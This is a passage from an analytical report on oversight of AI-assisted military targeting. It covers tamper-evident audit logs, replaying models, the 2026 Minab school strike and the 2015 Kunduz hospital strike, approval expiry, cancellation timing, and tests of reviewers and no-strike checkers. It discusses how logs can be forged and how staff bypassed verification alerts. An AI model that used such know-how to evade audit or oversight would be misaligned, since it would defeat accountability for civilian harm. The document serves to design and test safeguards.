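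Finally, engineers need rejected nominations to measure the system's errors. For the same reason, the log should include nominations that the checker blocked, because a model that keeps nominating buildings next to hospitals has a fault even if the checker stops every one. It should also include a random sample of objects that scored below the threshold.

The record of a rejected nomination of a person describes an innocent person as a possible combatant, and another system might later count it as evidence. Rejected nominations should therefore stay in a separate store that no nominating software can read.

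### Making alterations visible

Someone who faces an inquiry may want to change the log. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and for a good function such as SHA-256 nobody has found two texts that share one. Each record's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

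h(i) = H(h(i−1) joined with record i)

A toy version of H can be checked with a pocket calculator. It starts with the value 1. For each new record, it multiplies the previous value by 31, adds the number in the record, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. Someone later changes the record of how long the reviewer had the sheet open from 18 seconds to 900.

| Record | Number logged | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
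|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score, in hundredths | 74 | 105 | 105 |
| 2. Seconds the sheet was open | 18, changed to 900 | 282 | 167 |
| 3. Decision (1 means approved) | 1 | 767 | 193 |

If the forger changes only the 18, an auditor who recalculates the chain gets 167 where the log has 282. But a forger who controls the whole log can also replace 282 with 167 and 767 with 193, and the chain will be consistent. An auditor can detect this only if someone other than the forger holds the original 767. The same is true if the forger deletes record 3, because the shortened chain is still consistent and ends at 282.

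The toy function has a flaw that real ones avoid. Changing 18 seconds to 1,015 adds exactly 997, so every fingerprint stays the same.

In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta devised such chains to date documents, and their company later printed fingerprints in the New York Times, where nobody could alter every copy. A headquarters could send its latest fingerprint to an inspector general every few minutes. The inspector would learn nothing about the targets from it, and only records added since the last message could still be forged undetected.

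A hash chain does not prove that an entry is true. The outdated database entry for the school in Minab could have been stored in an intact chain for years. An officer can also type "two independent sources" when there was only one, or leave out an event. Auditors can catch some omissions by comparing the log with records that other people keep, such as a ship's count of the missiles it has fired.

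### Lost connections and wrong clocks

If a unit in the field loses its connection for hours, its device should keep its own chain and send it to the central log when the connection returns. Until then, nobody elsewhere holds the latest value, so a person with access to the device could rewrite the records from those hours. An artillery shell could also destroy the only copy, which is a reason to write the log to a second device in another vehicle.

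Wrong clocks can make an innocent officer look guilty. Suppose a console records the officer's approval at 10:03, and a video server records that footage of children in the yard arrived at 10:01. The officer appears to have ignored the children. But if the server's clock is four minutes slow, the footage arrived at 10:05, after the approval. Many devices take their time from satellite navigation signals, which enemies jam or falsify.

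Each device should log the difference between its clock and a reference clock whenever it can compare them. Hash chains are a second way to establish the order of events. If the console includes in each approval the fingerprint of the last item it received, the approval must have come after that item, whatever the clocks showed. If the fingerprint of some footage is missing, that footage probably had not reached the console by then.

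### Replaying the model

To learn why a system nominated a building as a target, engineers can rerun the system with the same model, rules, settings and data. The supplier may have retired that version of the model long before an inquiry starts, so the contract should require the supplier to leave a working copy with the armed force.

Even an exact copy of the model may not give the same answer. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Engineers can switch this off, but small differences remain because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of addition, which can vary between runs. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give very slightly different results. Such a difference can change one word, and with it the rest of the text. The log therefore has to include the original output, since it may not be possible to reproduce it.

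Replaying a model many times on the same file can show how likely its output was. Suppose engineers run a model 200 times on a file that wrongly lists a building as a barracks, and it nominates the building in 124 runs, or 62%. The true rate is probably between 55% and 69%. They then correct the entry and run the model another 200 times. It nominates the building in only six runs, so the wrong entry clearly caused most of the earlier nominations.

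The best available way to judge whether the outcome would have differed without the machine's recommendation is to give the file, mixed in with others, to reviewers who don't know the case. The officer can't repeat the decision under the same conditions, having since learned how the strike ended. If 14 of 20 reviewers approve the strike with the recommendation on the screen and only five of another 20 approve it without, the recommendation probably sways people like them. The test can't settle how this officer would have decided.

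### The strike on the school in Minab

The inquiry into the attack on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school shows what happens without public records. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the attack took place at around 10:45 a.m. on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. In March, two American officials disclosed a preliminary military finding that the United States had carried it out (The Intercept's *Pentagon Report*, 2026). President Trump had claimed otherwise. A formal investigation followed (WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). Officials later told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and that some Pentagon staff knew within hours who had fired them (summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*).

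Sources disagree about the number of dead:

| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| WYSU, March | At least 165 civilians |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer and The Intercept, March | At least 175 people |
| Iranian state media, quoted by Lyngaas in May | At least 168 children |
| Airwars | At least 157 people, including 123 children |
| UN-backed fact-finding mission, quoted by Hindustan Times | More than 150 people |
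| Bloomberg, quoted by Hindustan Times | 123 children |

Airwars' count of 157 people has the best support, because its researchers spent months identifying all of them by name. The count includes 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Some headlines mistakenly give 123 as the total. Airwars' count is a minimum, so it does not disprove the higher totals. The Iranian figure of 168 children is harder to reconcile with it, because it exceeds Airwars' total for children and adults.

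### What AI had to do with it

American forces used AI in the campaign. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to work in the Maven Smart System on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. But the declaration does not show what any model did with the file on the school.

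Accounts of the unreleased inquiry attribute the strike to several causes, including the outdated record and some staff members' excessive reliance on Maven. Officials also told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had reduced the time for checking targets, and they pointed to cuts in civilian-protection staff. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. A list compiled by hand from the same database could also have included the building.

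Another account is more favorable to the software. Three sources told CNN in July that the target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had bypassed them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Both could be right if the alerts appeared in a different program, or if the people who bypassed them were not the people who trusted Maven. A usable log would settle this quickly by showing whether an alert appeared, on whose screen, and who dismissed it.

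A record of rejected targets would also help explain why the strike spared a clinic that had opened in the same complex as the school barely a year earlier. Truthdig's opinion article *Release the Minab Report* raises this puzzle and argues that the attackers were either careless about the school or hit it on purpose. A simpler possibility is that somebody had updated the clinic's entry but not the school's. If the system had proposed the clinic and a reviewer or a no-strike check had rejected it, the record of that rejection would show that the safeguard that failed to protect the school had worked for the clinic nearby.

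### What Congress has asked and what has come out

When reporters asked Hegseth's office in March about AI's role in the strike, it referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons later asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to examine the strike, citing reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated data. Their letter also mentions an operation to intercept a ship, which American forces reportedly called off after AI-generated falsehoods entered an intelligence report. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

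FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports on a letter from Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia about Trump's own use of chatbots. They wrote that Americans had a right to know if the military had killed schoolchildren on "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot". No published evidence shows that this happened. Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* quotes a more cautious senator, who said there was "no reason to believe" that AI had been involved in targeting, but that she needed to know for a fact.

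The Pentagon gave its inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. Egypt Independent reports that, according to lawmakers, the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. The Associated Press (2026) found that more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials, journalists and Airwars. The UN-backed mission has since said in a non-binding report that there are reasonable grounds to believe the United States committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack.

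### The inspector general's review

People have to investigate what happened to fill in the last field in the log, the observed result. On 13 May, the DoD Inspector General (2026) published a review of the Pentagon's arrangements for doing this. The review assessed a 2022 plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions due by the end of September 2025.

By February 2025, most of the programme's 11 objectives were largely complete. That month, two senior officials proposed drastic cuts to the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but offices acted as if he had, and lost or reassigned much of the specialist staff. As far as the inspector could establish, the steering committee has not met since December 2024. By the deadline, the Pentagon had fully achieved none of the objectives. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection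 program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that partial restoration is possible.

The Army also stopped funding a data platform that would have collected reports of civilian harm in a standard format. The platform was due to open on 1 October 2025, but user testing had found it unusable, with serious problems in its interfaces and data management. The Pentagon still has to build a working system for keeping a common record.

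Two of the smaller findings matter for audits of decision-support systems. The Joint Staff had not set minimum standards for assessing civilian harm, such as a list of questions that every assessment should cover. It had also not defined how certain commanders must be before they treat a target as positively identified. Without that definition, an auditor who sees that a nomination scored 0.74 has no official standard to compare the score with.

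The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon might not comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, said the department did not need a plan to ensure compliance. He replied that it had appointed the official the law requires and that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence still had full-time staff. A critic quoted by The Intercept (2026) calls the centre "a shell on paper". The inspector general lists both of the review's recommendations as unresolved.

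The review shows that the Pentagon had fewer people to prevent a strike like the one in Minab or to establish quickly what had happened. It can't show that the cuts caused the Minab strike, because the inspector gathered the evidence before the war with Iran and the review does not concern AI.

### Secrecy, access and retention

Armed forces have good reasons to keep these logs secret. A record may reveal an informant or a drone's blind spots, and an enemy who learns the threshold can try to stay below it. But armed forces can let inspectors read the logs without exposing them to the enemy. The Pentagon denied its own inspector general access to the tool that tracked the civilian-harm plan, and refused a request to observe a committee meeting, although the review was more about paperwork than targets.

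Different people need different parts of the log:

- The inspector general and military prosecutors need all of it, without asking permission from the command under investigation.
- The responsible committees of Congress need the complete file on any strike that killed civilians, in a secure room if necessary. Senators have reportedly tried to withhold 75% of Hegseth's travel budget until he hands over such files.
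- The supplier needs enough technical data to repair faults, but no names or locations.
- Survivors and families need to know who carried out the attack and why.
- The public can have totals, such as how many nominations reviewers rejected and how many approved targets proved false.

Superiors who want more targets should not see individual reviewers' times and rejections, because they could use this information to pressure the slowest and most careful reviewers on the shift.

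Censoring a record before release would normally mean that it no longer matches its fingerprint. Engineers can avoid this by fingerprinting every field separately and combining the results. A reader who receives a record with the informant's name blacked out gets that field's fingerprint in place of the name, and can still verify that nobody changed the rest. Each field also needs a long random number included in its fingerprint, because otherwise a reader could guess a short entry, calculate its fingerprint and see whether it matches.

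Records should be kept long enough for the slowest possible inquiry, since war-crimes cases may begin decades after the event. According to FedScoop, the National Archives tells American agencies to keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on it for decisions. Keeping every hour of video forever would be expensive, so an armed force might keep everything connected with an attack and a random sample of the rest. It can delete old files but leave their digital fingerprints in the record chain, and it must stop all deletion once someone reports civilian harm.

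### Do logs shift blame to the last operator?

A log could make it easier to punish the wrong person, because the officer who pressed "approve" leaves the clearest trace of anyone involved in a strike. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame and protect the system around them.

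In a civilian case in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Records showed that the safety driver had been streaming a television programme, and that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Investigators also criticised Uber's safety practices. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

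After Minab, several organisations directed responsibility away from themselves. Palantir disclaimed responsibility for the data. Amnesty International USA accuses Anthropic's chief executive of being quick to blame an unnamed "human" who made the final decision, while admitting that he did not know whether the military had used his company's software to select targets. Hegseth's assurance that humans make the decisions also implies that the person at the end of the process is responsible.

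An operator is worse off without a log. An officer who had 20 seconds, a misleading screen and a queue of 90 cases can prove those conditions only if someone recorded them. From the Warehouse 12 record, an investigator can see which operations chief lowered the threshold and how many more nominations reached the reviewers as a result. A log that starts at the approval button will incriminate whoever pressed it, so it should also cover those who maintained the data, changed the rules, set the daily number of targets and dismissed the alerts.

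That reply is right about what a log can contain, but not about how institutions use it. The Uber records also exposed the company's failures, but only the driver went to court. Much of the pressure on an operator is also spoken, like the shouting that B. described in the Israeli army, so the software doesn't record it. According to Just Security, one Senate proposal, Adam Schiff's HALO Act, would require systems to distinguish human actions from machine actions and commanders to establish a clear chain of command. The bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it might not apply to a stand-alone decision-support system.

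In civil aviation, accident investigators look for causes without apportioning blame, and prosecutors work independently of them. Armed forces could separate the two inquiries in the same way, and require accident investigators to report on data, software, orders and workload before anyone decides whether to discipline the operator. The operator should also have the right to see the complete record, including the parts that embarrass their superiors.

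## Cancelling an action before it takes effect

An audit log helps investigators after an attack, but Article 57 requires attackers to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. They can do this only until the last cancellation point, and they have fewer options with each stage leading up to it.

### What people can still undo

| Stage | What people can still do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
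| Nomination | Withdraw it from the target list | Another headquarters keeps using an old copy of the list |
| Approval | Revoke it | The crew already has the order and never hears of the change |
| Launch | Hold fire or turn the aircraft back | The message arrives after the weapon has left |
| Flight | Divert or disarm the weapon, if it can receive commands | The link fails, or the weapon comes down on something else |
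| Effect | Stop further fire and help the wounded | Nobody can reverse the deaths |

Withdrawing a nomination takes almost no effort, but revoking an approval is harder. Even after the database entry is changed, the attack can still go ahead until everyone who holds the order has confirmed the change.

Weapons differ greatly in how late people can intervene. Controllers can redirect newer versions of the American Tomahawk cruise missile to a different target in flight by satellite link. The operator of a Switchblade, a small drone with a warhead, can call off its attack shortly before impact. A crew guiding a bomb by laser can sometimes move the laser spot, and with it the bomb, to empty ground. A satellite-guided bomb without a radio link flies to its stored coordinates whatever anyone learns after its release. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a possible future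 missile that would find its target by computer vision and that nobody could overrule after launch.

A link to the weapon helps only if someone learns of the error in time. Tomahawks reportedly hit the school in Minab, and the published accounts mention nobody who realised while the missiles were in flight that it was a school.

A gun crew cannot recall a shell it has fired, but it can decide not to fire the next one, so a long bombardment offers many chances to stop.

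### Is there enough time?

People can stop a weapon in flight only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit ≤ flight time − final period without control

An order to cancel must reach the weapon before the last cancellation point. Suppose an observer takes 30 seconds after launch to notice a family's car beside the target, a commander takes 40 seconds to decide, and the order takes 10 seconds to reach the weapon, for a total of 80 seconds. The weapon flies for 90 seconds but accepts no commands in the last 15, so the order arrives five seconds after the 75-second cutoff.

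The table compares several improvements. For the last column, the observer looks at this target once a minute, so the time to notice is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 seconds, with an average of 30.

| Change | Seconds needed on average | Seconds available | Margin | Attacks stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 75 | −5 | 42% |
| Order travels in 5 seconds | 75 | 75 | 0 | 50% |
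| Weapon accepts commands until 5 seconds before impact | 80 | 85 | +5 | 58% |
| Commander decides in 20 seconds | 60 | 75 | +15 | 75% |
| Observer looks every 30 seconds | 65 | 75 | +10 | 83% |
| Observer may stop the attack without asking, in 5 seconds | 45 | 75 | +30 | 100% |

Halving the commander's decision time gives a larger average margin than looking twice as often, but looking twice as often stops more attacks because it removes the longest delays. Letting the observer stop the attack without asking helps most on both measures. It will also cause more mistaken cancellations, since the observer has less time and perhaps less information than the commander. Those mistakes are usually acceptable, because a commander can often attack a lawful target later.

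These figures assume the car was already visible at launch. If it arrives 20 seconds later, the available time shrinks by 20 seconds, and only the last change in the table still leaves enough time on average.

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one that lets operators intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon meets that definition only if its operators have enough time to intervene, but the directive doesn't specify how much. Evaluators would have to measure each delay with real crews, because a specification sheet can list the speed of the radio link but not how long a commander hesitates.

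### The Kunduz hospital, 3 October 2015

The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, shows how slowly a warning can travel. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders, ran the hospital. No machine-learning system nominated it as a target, but the attacking force and the charity both published accounts detailed enough to follow the warnings almost minute by minute.

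According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), a gunship was supporting American special forces and their Afghan partners. The Afghans planned to raid a government compound that the American ground commander believed the Taliban held. The commander could not see the compound from his position. The gunship had moved away from the city to avoid a threat from the ground, which made its sensors less accurate, and the coordinates he supplied seemed to point to an empty field. The crew searched nearby and found a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital.

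When the gunship moved back over the city, the same coordinates led a sensor operator to a different compound, the correct one. He asked the crew to make sure they had the right place before declaring anyone hostile. The navigator asked the ground controller for a better description but did not mention the second compound. The controller described a walled compound with an arched gate on the north side, which seemed to fit the hospital.

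Several pieces of information could have prevented the attack or shortened it:

| Information | How far it got | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's entry on the no-strike list, from October 2014 | The American military database | Planners did not consult the list for the operation |
| The hospital's coordinates, which MSF sent again on 29 September | At least 35 people by e-mail | The e-mail to the gunship did not arrive before the attack, and nobody checked |
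| The discovery of a second compound | The gunship's crew | The navigator did not pass it to the ground |
| The coordinates of the building the crew was about to hit | The air headquarters, one minute before firing | Staff did not read them back or plot them on a map |
| MSF's call during the attack | The special operations headquarters | Staff questioned the crew but did not order a cease-fire |

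The gunship's crew opened fire at 2:08 a.m. MSF (2015) logged its first call to the American-led command at 2:19. Staff at the special operations headquarters then asked the crew for the target's coordinates and whether their fire had affected the hospital, the Kunduz Trauma Center, which the staff believed was south of the target. The crew replied that all their fire had landed in and around a T-shaped building. Neither the staff nor the crew realised that this building was the Trauma Center.

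The investigators found that the firing continued for eight minutes after headquarters queried the target. At 2:33 an officer who had called MSF back to confirm the location returned to the operations centre and said, "You're hitting the Trauma Center." Headquarters telephoned the ground commander, whose controller radioed the gunship at about 2:38.

The headquarters took 11 minutes to hear of the error, another 14 to confirm it and five more to get an order to the crew. In that half-hour the crew fired 211 rounds. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* says that the ground commander halted the strike at about 2:38, and that several personnel took inadequate steps after the first warning. The investigation's detailed narrative puts the last round on the hospital at 2:37, a minute before the radio call, so the order may have come too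 late to stop anything.

The investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF (2016) later gave a toll of 42 dead, including 14 of its staff.

MSF's account of the timing differs. In its review, MSF says the attack lasted about an hour, and according to its log, staff were still asking the American-led command to stop the strikes at 2:56. The reply at 2:59 was "I'll do my best, praying for you all". The official figure is probably more reliable for how long the gunship fired, because the investigators had the aircraft's video and audio recordings. But the log is good evidence of another failure, because on the official timeline the firing had ended about 20 minutes earlier, and the person answering MSF's messages apparently did not know it.

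Headquarters staff wanted to verify the call from MSF before they acted on it. Pausing the strike first would have been safer, because the gunship crew could have stopped firing, circled, and resumed if the warning proved false. The pause would probably have put no one in danger, since the Afghan convoy was still about nine kilometres from its objective when the ground commander authorised the strike, and nobody was shooting at it.

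U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) lists the changes that followed. American forces began loading the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off, so that crews would depend less on messages sent during flight. They also gave MSF direct contact details for their command centre. These changes address the missing e-mail and the slow warning. The public list contains no rule to stop firing first and verify afterwards, although the revised procedures are classified and may include one.

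### Approvals that expire

An approval rests on what the commander knew when giving it, so it should expire at a set time. After that, the fire-control program treats the attack as unapproved, without anyone having to send a stop order.

The right period depends on how fast the facts change. Suppose that at half of the houses in a town, different people are inside after eight hours, and that the chance of a change is the same at every moment. If a commander accepts a 5% risk that the approval is out of date, it should expire after

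8 hours × log₂(1 / 0.95) = 0.59 hours,

or about 36 minutes. That is much shorter than most people would guess from a figure of eight hours. An approval to attack a runway could last far longer. Renewal should require an observation made after the previous approval.

Some facts change before an approval expires. The system can suspend the approval and ask for re-confirmation when new data arrives, but video arrives continuously, and an officer who has to confirm every frame will soon stop reading the requests. Engineers therefore need a short list of triggers, such as these:

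- Someone adds a nearby building to the no-strike list.
- People appear who were not in the images the commander saw.
- The target moves further than the known position error.
- Two readings of the same coordinates lead to different buildings.

The rule about coordinates would have forced the crew over Kunduz to resolve the discrepancy before firing. The external checker can apply such rules.

Evidence can also turn out to be false. Suppose an analyst learns that an informant invented a report, and that 14 nominations depend on it. Nine await review, four have been approved, and a weapon is already flying towards the remaining target. If every nomination lists its sources, a program can find all 14 at once. It can then withdraw the nine, suspend the four approvals and alert the person who can divert the weapon. Reviewers can reconsider any nomination that still has enough evidence without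 the report.

Copies of the report make this harder. A language model may have merged the informant's story into a summary, and another analyst may have quoted the summary. Every document that repeats the claim has to keep the source links, or the program will miss nominations that still depend on the claim.

### Who can stop an attack

One person should be able to stop an attack, even though approving it may take several. Suppose three people watch an attack and judge it independently, each with a 60% chance of spotting a problem. At least one will spot it 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, of the time. If each also wrongly stops 2% of sound attacks, together they will stop about 6% of them.

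As with second reviewers, the benefit is smaller if all three watch the same video. People may also stay silent because they expect a colleague to speak. The sensor operator over Kunduz voiced doubts more than once, but nobody decided to hold fire because of them. Crews need to practise stopping attacks, and commanders need to accept that some stops will be mistaken. Otherwise, several people will have only formal authority to cancel an attack.

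The system must also check that a stop order is genuine, because an enemy who could forge one could save any target from attack. American land-based nuclear missiles have a self-destruct command on test flights but not in service. A common argument against adding one to missiles in service is that an enemy might obtain the code.

Digital signatures largely solve this problem for orders from inside the armed force. The weapon's computer can check a signature in a fraction of a second, and a serial number prevents an enemy from reusing a recorded stop order. A manual procedure is much slower. Twenty seconds with a code book would use more than a quarter of the 75 seconds in the earlier example.

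A doctor under bombardment has no military signing key, so the armed force can register hospitals' telephone numbers and positions in advance and treat a call from a registered number as grounds for an immediate pause. Staff would then confirm the pause or lift it. An enemy might fake such calls, so the pause should be short and cover only the place the caller names. Pausing works for gunships and weapons that can circle. If a missile cannot circle, staff have to decide at once whether to divert it.

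### When the link is lost

If a weapon loses contact with its operators, they cannot cancel its attack. Someone has to decide before launch whether it should then continue, break off, or circle for a set time while it tries to reconnect. Breaking off by default is attractive because it prevents an attack from continuing when nobody can cancel it. However, the weapon then needs a safe place to come down, which may be hard to find over a city.

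The military objection to a weapon that stops by default is that an enemy could defeat it by jamming its radio. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09, argues that American forces need more autonomy because they may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. He also points to Ukraine, where electronic warfare disrupts remotely piloted systems. An enemy would probably jam most heavily around the targets it values most, so the weapon might fail where commanders most need it.

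The directive does not rule out this argument. It lists jamming and poor communications among the causes of failure, but says that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets". A jammed weapon cannot obtain operator input, so the directive's clause on time and area requires it to stop once it exceeds its limits. Within those limits, the directive has no separate rule requiring it to stop because the link has failed.

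Stopping by default gives up more sound attacks when people would rarely have used the link to cancel. Suppose that staff with a working link cancel one in 100 attacks on warships at sea and 20 in 100 attacks on houses. If an enemy jams every link, stopping by default gives up 99 sound attacks on ships to prevent one wrongful attack. With houses, it gives up 80 to prevent 20, any of which could kill a family.

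The objection is therefore strong for a warship far from civilian traffic and weak for a house. A commander could allow the weapon to continue without its link against the ship, within a small area and for a few minutes, but require it to break off from the house. Making this choice before launch also shows whether an attack is acceptable only because it can be cancelled. A weapon that continues without its link cannot be recalled once an enemy jams it, so a commander who would not launch an unrecallable weapon at a house has the same reason not to launch this one.

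Jamming cannot stop an approval from expiring, because the weapon stores the expiry time and needs only a reliable clock. A second link on another frequency also helps, as does letting the attack continue through a signal loss of a few seconds.

Losing a communications link can also remove a safeguard before anyone fires. The gunship over Kunduz lost an important communications system on its way to the city and arrived without the no-strike list. The investigators concluded that the crew should have asked its operations centre for the information. A stricter rule would forbid attacks on buildings until the crew had the list, with an exception for troops in immediate danger.

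### Prior approval and veto

A human in the loop must approve an attack before it happens, while a human on the loop can only veto it. Both arrangements let a person stop an attack, but if that person is busy, confused or cut off, the attack goes ahead unless it needed prior approval.

A veto also requires people to notice a problem without any prompt. Students in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation did this badly when they relied on an automated aid. Dorsey and Bo say that speed, cognitive bias and system error can distort oversight when people and machines work together on targeting. Each is especially dangerous with a veto, because an overseer who does nothing in effect allows the attack.

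Faster attacks leave less time for each check, and adding more systems divides the attention of the person checking them. The table shows how many attacks go ahead unchecked when one person holds the veto, assuming that a proper check takes 30 seconds and all the attacks begin at once.

| Time in which a veto can work | 1 attack | 5 attacks | 20 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | 0 | 0 | 10 |
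| 75 seconds | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| 20 seconds | 1 | 5 | 20 |

If the same attacks needed prior approval, those nobody had checked would not proceed until an officer approved them. A hurried officer might still approve them after a glance, but could also slow the process by withholding approval.

Defenders of the veto can point again to ships' defences, where waiting can be deadly. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing naval gun, is normally under an operator's direct control. Horowitz explains that the operator can switch it to automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. A veto over each shot is least useful then, because the operator can no longer follow every threat. The arrangement is still defensible, since the threats are mostly missiles and aircraft approaching the ship.

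Horowitz would rather not speak of humans "in" or "on" the loop, because this suggests continuous supervision that even many ordinary weapons do not have. He would instead emphasise the human judgement that authorises force before anyone uses the weapon. He is right that a veto is often unavailable once a weapon is in flight, which makes careful approval more important. But his argument is no reason to replace prior approval with a veto when there is time for both, as there usually is when software nominates a building.

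The most protective arrangement requires approval before the attack and lets a person veto it afterwards if new facts emerge. The number of simultaneous attacks then has to stay within what the people watching can supervise. If the veto window lasts 75 seconds and each check takes 30, one person can supervise two attacks, so 20 attacks would need ten people. A headquarters with only three people should launch no more than six at a time.

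## Testing whether the safeguards work

A headquarters that lets three people supervise six attacks needs evidence that those three can stop all six. The model's error rates do not provide that evidence, because the people and equipment around the model can fail even when it performs well.

A change that improves the model can weaken the other safeguards. In the earlier example, loosening the threshold raised the share of targets found from 90% to 98%, which would count as progress in a test of detection alone. But it also raised the number of nominations from 585 to 1,583. Four reviewers working six hours each to check them all in a day would have 55 seconds per nomination instead of about two and a half minutes. Testers would see the damage to the review only if they also tested the reviewers.

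They therefore need to test the model, the screen, the people, the hard limits and the communications together, at the pace of a real operation. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 supports this approach for weapons. Its glossary lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure, alongside software faults.

Testing a whole system can reveal failures even when one part works, as it did in airport security. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried prohibited items past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, an alarm went off correctly, but the officer who then searched the investigator missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

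Each safeguard needs its own measurable result within the larger test:

| Safeguard | Test | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Plant false nominations among the others | Share of planted nominations that reviewers reject, and share of correct ones they reject too |
| Explanation | Remove the evidence that the explanation calls decisive and rerun the model | Share of cases in which the score changes as the explanation stated |
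| Hard limits | Submit prohibited proposals of every kind the rules cover | Number that the checker lets through |
| Audit log | Ask outsiders to reconstruct decisions from the log alone | Share of correct answers, and time taken |
| Cancellation | Raise an alarm during a simulated attack while links are poor | Share of attacks stopped in time, and the longest delays |

### Planted false nominations

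In a seeded-error test, testers plant known errors and count how many of them reviewers catch. Airports do this with software that inserts a picture of a gun into the X-ray image of a real bag. For targeting, testers can mix false nominations into an exercise without telling reviewers which are false. The exercise network must have no connection to weapons or live target lists, so that a planted file can never become a real target.

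Suppose reviewers reject 48 of 60 planted false nominations, or 80%. With so few cases, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 88%. If these reviewers handled the 585 nominations from the earlier example and approved 95% of the correct ones, between 41% and 65% of the targets they approved would be false. A headquarters could narrow both ranges by planting more errors.

The overall rate can also hide a serious weakness. For example, reviewers might reject 29 of 30 files that contain a visible contradiction, but only 19 of 30 that rest on an outdated record. Testers should report these rates separately. They should also model some of the planted files on real mistakes, such as the Minab entry, because planting only obvious errors would make the reviewers look better than they are.

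An exercise full of planted false nominations could overstate how well reviewers will catch them when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

### Explanations, limits and logs

The explanation sheet for the fictional Warehouse 12 states that without the crate video the score would fall from 0.74 to 0.38. Testers can check this by removing the video and running the model again. They can also remove an item that the model supposedly did not use, which should leave the score unchanged. If the sheet is right in 170 of 200 such trials, it misdescribes the model in the other 30, or 15%. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to buy only decision-support systems that produce faithful, readable reasoning and whose suppliers declare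 any limits on interpretability. Without a test like this one, a buyer would have to rely on the supplier's assurance that the reasoning is faithful.

People who did not build the checker should test the hard limits by trying to get prohibited proposals past it. They should test every rule, include incomplete and contradictory data, and repeat the tests after each change. The checker's rules are simple enough that if even one prohibited proposal gets through, the checker has a fault that needs fixing.

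Even a perfect checker depends on its no-strike list, so testers should test the list as well. They could take 200 schools and clinics from an independent source and count how many are missing from the list. If 12 are missing, the checker leaves about 6% of schools and clinics unprotected. Testers should also add a fictional clinic to an exercise copy of the list and time how long the new entry takes to reach every headquarters and aircraft.

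To test the log, observers at an exercise secretly record the reviewers' screens. Outsiders then receive only the log and try to work out what the system recommended, on what evidence, and what the reviewer saw. With three answers per decision, twenty decisions give 60 answers to check against the recordings. The testers can also alter a few log entries to see whether the outsiders notice. The testers cannot mark answers about whether the outcome would have differed without the recommendation, because nobody knows the correct answer.

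### Cancellation drills

In a cancellation drill, timing should start when the warning arrives, for example when someone playing a doctor telephones headquarters. In Kunduz, most of the delay came before headquarters tried to send a stop order, so testing only the radio would not have revealed it.

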